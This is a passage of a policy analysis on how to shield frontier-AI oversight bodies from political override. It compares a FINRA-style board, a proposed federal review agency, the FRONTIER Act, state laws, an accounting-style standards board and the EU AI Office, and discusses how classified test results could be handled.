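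Appeals look like an easier way to override the board. A developer that lost a dispute could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court. If the supervisor sided with the developer, the developer would have no reason to go to court, so the supervisor's decision to clear the model would be final unless the board had its own right to sue.

The government might not need to use any of these powers. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. On an AI board with the same numbers, two public members who feared losing to China could join the 10 industry members to form a majority for early release.

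The board's funding would be harder to cut than a federal agency's because it would come from a levy on companies that supply computing power, with a minimum set by statute. The supervisor could still leave seats empty by vetoing one nominee after another, unless members stayed on until their successors took office.

Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory. Until then, Thomas suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act and require federal suppliers to meet its standards. The same president or a later one could withdraw that support just as easily.

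### Rasser's review agency

Martijn Rasser wants Congress to build a federal agency around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If someone reported an urgent danger, it would have 72 hours to check the claim before it could impose a temporary order, and another 30 days to justify that order in writing.

Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough, even though developers spend months probing their own models, because the agency would only be checking a specific claim against test results it already held. If Amazon had reported its jailbreak to such an agency, for example, officials could have tried it on Fable 5 and compared the results with those from the earlier review.

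The agency's leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, but a fixed term no longer prevents dismissal. The president could also give them orders. Rasser agrees with critics that today's CAISI is politicised, but argues that this is a reason to pass a statute. He adds that the existing system is open to capture, as Amazon's private report suggests, and he is right that his agency would be an improvement. Its duty to publish unclassified findings would also make interference easier to notice, though it could not stop a dismissal.

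Two of Rasser's safeguards could help a government that wanted to weaken the agency:

- *Restrictions lapse when the agency misses a deadline.* This protects companies from another open-ended shutdown. But a president who left the agency short of staff could make it miss its deadlines, and the restrictions would end without an order from anyone.
- *The agency's authority expires unless Congress renews it.* Unlike the expiry date on Section 702, this one would give leverage to people who want to be rid of the overseer, including a president who can veto the renewal.

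Rasser also wants a new emergency power with time limits and court review, so that officials would not have to stretch export-control law. But unless Congress also closed off the old powers, a commerce secretary could still send another letter like the one of 12 June.

### Bills in Congress

In July, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of frontier AI. The commerce secretary would choose this official without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* treats this exception as a drafting quirk, because an earlier version gave the job to CAISI's director, whom the secretary also chose. A separate text from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the secretary,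 acting through an under secretary, appoint CAISI's director.

The power to appoint an official normally includes the power to dismiss them. Under the FRONTIER Act, Howard Lutnick, the official who took Fable 5 off the market, could therefore have chosen and dismissed the main American AI regulator.

Supporters point to the bill's rules on outside audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement on Capitol Releases, but also asked for improvements. Auditors outside the government would be harder to silence than a single official. But the July text dropped the earlier draft's protections for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that an employee could report a danger confidentially to the under secretary and then lose their job.

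By September, senators negotiating a stronger bill had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, said guardrails for frontier models made sense to him, while Trump saw no role for Congress. Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

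The law professor Stavros Gadinis quotes that post in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), where he argues that every federal proposal is flawed because the president could dismiss the head of the overseeing body. He describes Thune's plan as an office with the power to block a release, Bernie Sanders's as a pause until a new cabinet agency is in place, and the Treasury's as a body that would report to a Treasury official instead of the SEC.

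Under Sanders's pause, a president could not get more models released by refusing to set up the agency, because that would prolong the pause. Gadinis does not mention this advantage. But the pause would also give a president who wanted models released a strong reason to open the agency quickly under a compliant head.

### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft will lapse if they don't pass before the new Democratic Congress takes over in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to start again. Trahan plans a bill that would have independent experts test leading models against safety standards, according to the Reuters report *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026). Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency that could police developers. Senator Chris Van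 Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate, wants mandatory independent evaluations and a joint committee on AI, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026).

Trump can veto any of this legislation, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override him. Thune's views will therefore still matter after he loses the majority, because Democrats would need many Republican votes. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass each year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at Raymond James, thought legislation was much more likely than people expected, particularly after a crisis. Even then, Trump would appoint the first leaders of any new federal agency, and he could demand control over it in return for his signature.

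The stock market's reaction to the election gave some idea of how investors might respond to an override. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the vote, partly because investors expected the new Congress to slow AI development and partly because they doubted that the industry's spending would pay off. Bond investors can punish a government that interferes with its central bank, but technology investors seemed to fear oversight itself, so AI shares might well rise if a president cut a safety test short.

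### Standards on the accounting model

Gadinis would keep the standard-setter entirely outside government. AI companies already publish safety frameworks and let some outsiders test their models, but they lack a common written standard and independent auditors to check that each company meets it, a problem he thinks accounting has solved for itself.

Professional bodies founded an international committee in London in 1973 to write accounting standards, and for 25 years it operated like a club. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards until the committee changed. In 2001 a board replaced it, whose members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's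 standards.

No president could dismiss such a board, and if one country dropped its standards, companies would still have to meet them elsewhere. But in October 2008, during the banking crisis, the accounting board let banks reclassify some investments so they could avoid reporting losses. It skipped its usual consultation because the European Union was threatening to write its own exception. Its American counterpart relaxed its rules the following April, three weeks after members of Congress threatened to legislate. Both boards kept their members and legal independence, but they gave way because a private standard matters only as long as governments require companies to use it.

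An AI standard would face the same threat if a government came to think the tests were helping China. Someone other than the companies would also need to choose the auditors, because a company that picks its own can avoid the strict ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal office that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. That would address the companies' influence over the choice, but it would again rely on a federal official whom the president could dismiss and who could assign the most lenient auditor to a favoured company.

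### State laws

The president cannot dismiss the state officials who enforce state AI laws. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

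These laws mainly produce information. They do not create a state body that must approve a model before release, so a federal official who wants to move quickly has little to override. If a state started blocking releases, the federal government would have a much stronger reason to intervene.

Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal law that displaces them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt, in June. Their July bill was narrower, but its sponsor's summary listed the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would displace. The Senate draft would also override state laws. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* reports that the administration has also tried to tie federal infrastructure money to how a state regulates AI. This puts pressure on states without a vote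 in Congress.

Supporters of pre-emption want one national standard, and a developer would find one set of deadlines easier to follow than three. But pre-emption would replace state officials, whom the president cannot dismiss, with a federal official whom the president's commerce secretary can dismiss. If the new federal office lost its staff or lost a case in court, the state laws would not take effect again unless the federal statute provided for it.

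### The EU AI Office and the military exclusion

The European Union's AI Office already has binding powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell. It can demand documents, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The office is part of the European Commission, which is the sole enforcer of these rules, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

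National governments are not allowed to give commissioners orders, but nothing makes the AI Office independent of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington and wants Europe's AI industry to grow. The EU can also amend the AI Act by ordinary legislation, without the unanimous agreement needed to change the European Central Bank's legal protections.

The office's reach depends partly on how the Commission interprets the law. The Act's definition of a serious incident could be read to exclude a major hack that caused no physical damage. The Commission's guidelines include such hacks, but a later Commission could rewrite the guidelines to exclude them.

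The bigger gap is in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member country, and governments did not want the EU inspecting their weapons or spies.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A system on sale to both hospitals and armies must still comply with the Act, and if an army lends its system to the police for ordinary crime, the Act covers that use. The article also refers to AI systems, not to the general-purpose models inside them. Selling a model to a military customer therefore does not exempt its developer from the rules on models, though the position is less clear for a model trained only for the armed forces.

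The AI Office has no authority over uses within the exclusion. If a European defence ministry wanted a model for autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon wanted Claude without limits, the Act would not prohibit that use. Each government also initially decides which of its systems serve national security. A company or citizen could challenge that decision in court, but only if they knew the system existed.

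### Who could override each design

The table assumes that legislators adopt each proposal roughly as its authors describe it and leave other security laws unchanged.

| Design | Who could dismiss its leaders | Who could instruct it | Who could bypass it | Who could silence it | Who could starve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA-style body (Thomas's version) | Only its own board, but the president could dismiss the supervisor | The supervisor, through its power over rules and appeals | Commerce Department or Pentagon, under existing security laws | Agencies that classify findings or withdraw clearances | The supervisor, by vetoing nominees |
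| Rasser's review agency | President | President | Same as above | Agencies that classify findings | Congress, or a president who leaves posts empty |
| FRONTIER Act office | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | Same as above | Commerce secretary | Congress or the commerce secretary |
| Thune's office or Sanders's agency | President | President | Same as above | President | Congress, or a president who leaves posts empty |
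| Standards board on the accounting model | No government, though regulators might veto new members | Nobody formally, but governments could threaten to drop its standards | Any government that adopts other standards | Agencies that keep test results from its auditors | No government directly |
| State laws | The state's own government or voters | The state's own government | Congress, by pre-emption | Federal agencies that hold classified results | State legislatures |
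| EU AI Office | European Commission | European Commission | National governments, for military and security uses | European Commission | European Commission and the EU's budget authorities |

### When the test result is a secret

Secrecy is a problem for every American design, because some test results would be dangerous to publish. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national-security secret. A finding that a model can break into a power station's controls would be one. The overseer would also hold unreleased models from every leading company, which would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

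Nguyen and colleagues see a danger on either side. If the security agencies take over the results, the overseer becomes an extra branch of the intelligence services without the usual protections. If they stay too far away, nobody may examine a dangerous ability until a rival discovers it. They propose letting a small group of intelligence staff use what they know about threats to improve the tests, without letting the government write them. Results would then go out at three levels:

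1. Everyone would see an unclassified rating.
2. The developer would also receive confidential findings about its model.
3. Only people with security clearance would see classified details of what the model could do.

In the power-station example, the public would learn that the model had failed its hacking test, the developer would learn which safeguards had not worked, and cleared officials would learn how the attack went. This arrangement would have helped in June 2026, when the government gave Anthropic no written details of the flaw it wanted fixed.

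The levels must be set before the first finding, while nobody knows whom it will embarrass. After that, officials can argue that publishing even the rating would help an enemy, and outsiders cannot check the claim. The United States has partly missed this chance, since Trump's June order classified the government's hacking tests and officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports.

A disclosure rule can also fail after Congress enacts it. For example, the government missed the legal deadline for releasing the FISA Court's March ruling. The public rating would be safer if the statute declared it unclassified and let the overseer publish it without anyone's permission.

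Security clearances also weaken the main advantage of a private overseer. Thomas expects its examiners to need them for the most sensitive hacking and biological tests. The executive branch grants clearances, and courts rarely question its decisions to revoke them. Trump revoked the clearances of dozens of former officials in 2025. A president who could not dismiss a private body's examiner might still be able to keep that person from those tests by revoking their clearance.

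### When the government depends on the model

Dependence is hard to prevent by drafting, because it comes from how widely people use a model.

Rasser's agency could choose from a range of remedies rather than only approve or withdraw a model, which would let it act on most problems without causing a crisis. It could order a patch and extra monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, limit who may use a riskier model, and save emergency orders for acute threats. But whenever the agency concluded that a model had to be withdrawn, the government could press it to choose a milder remedy.
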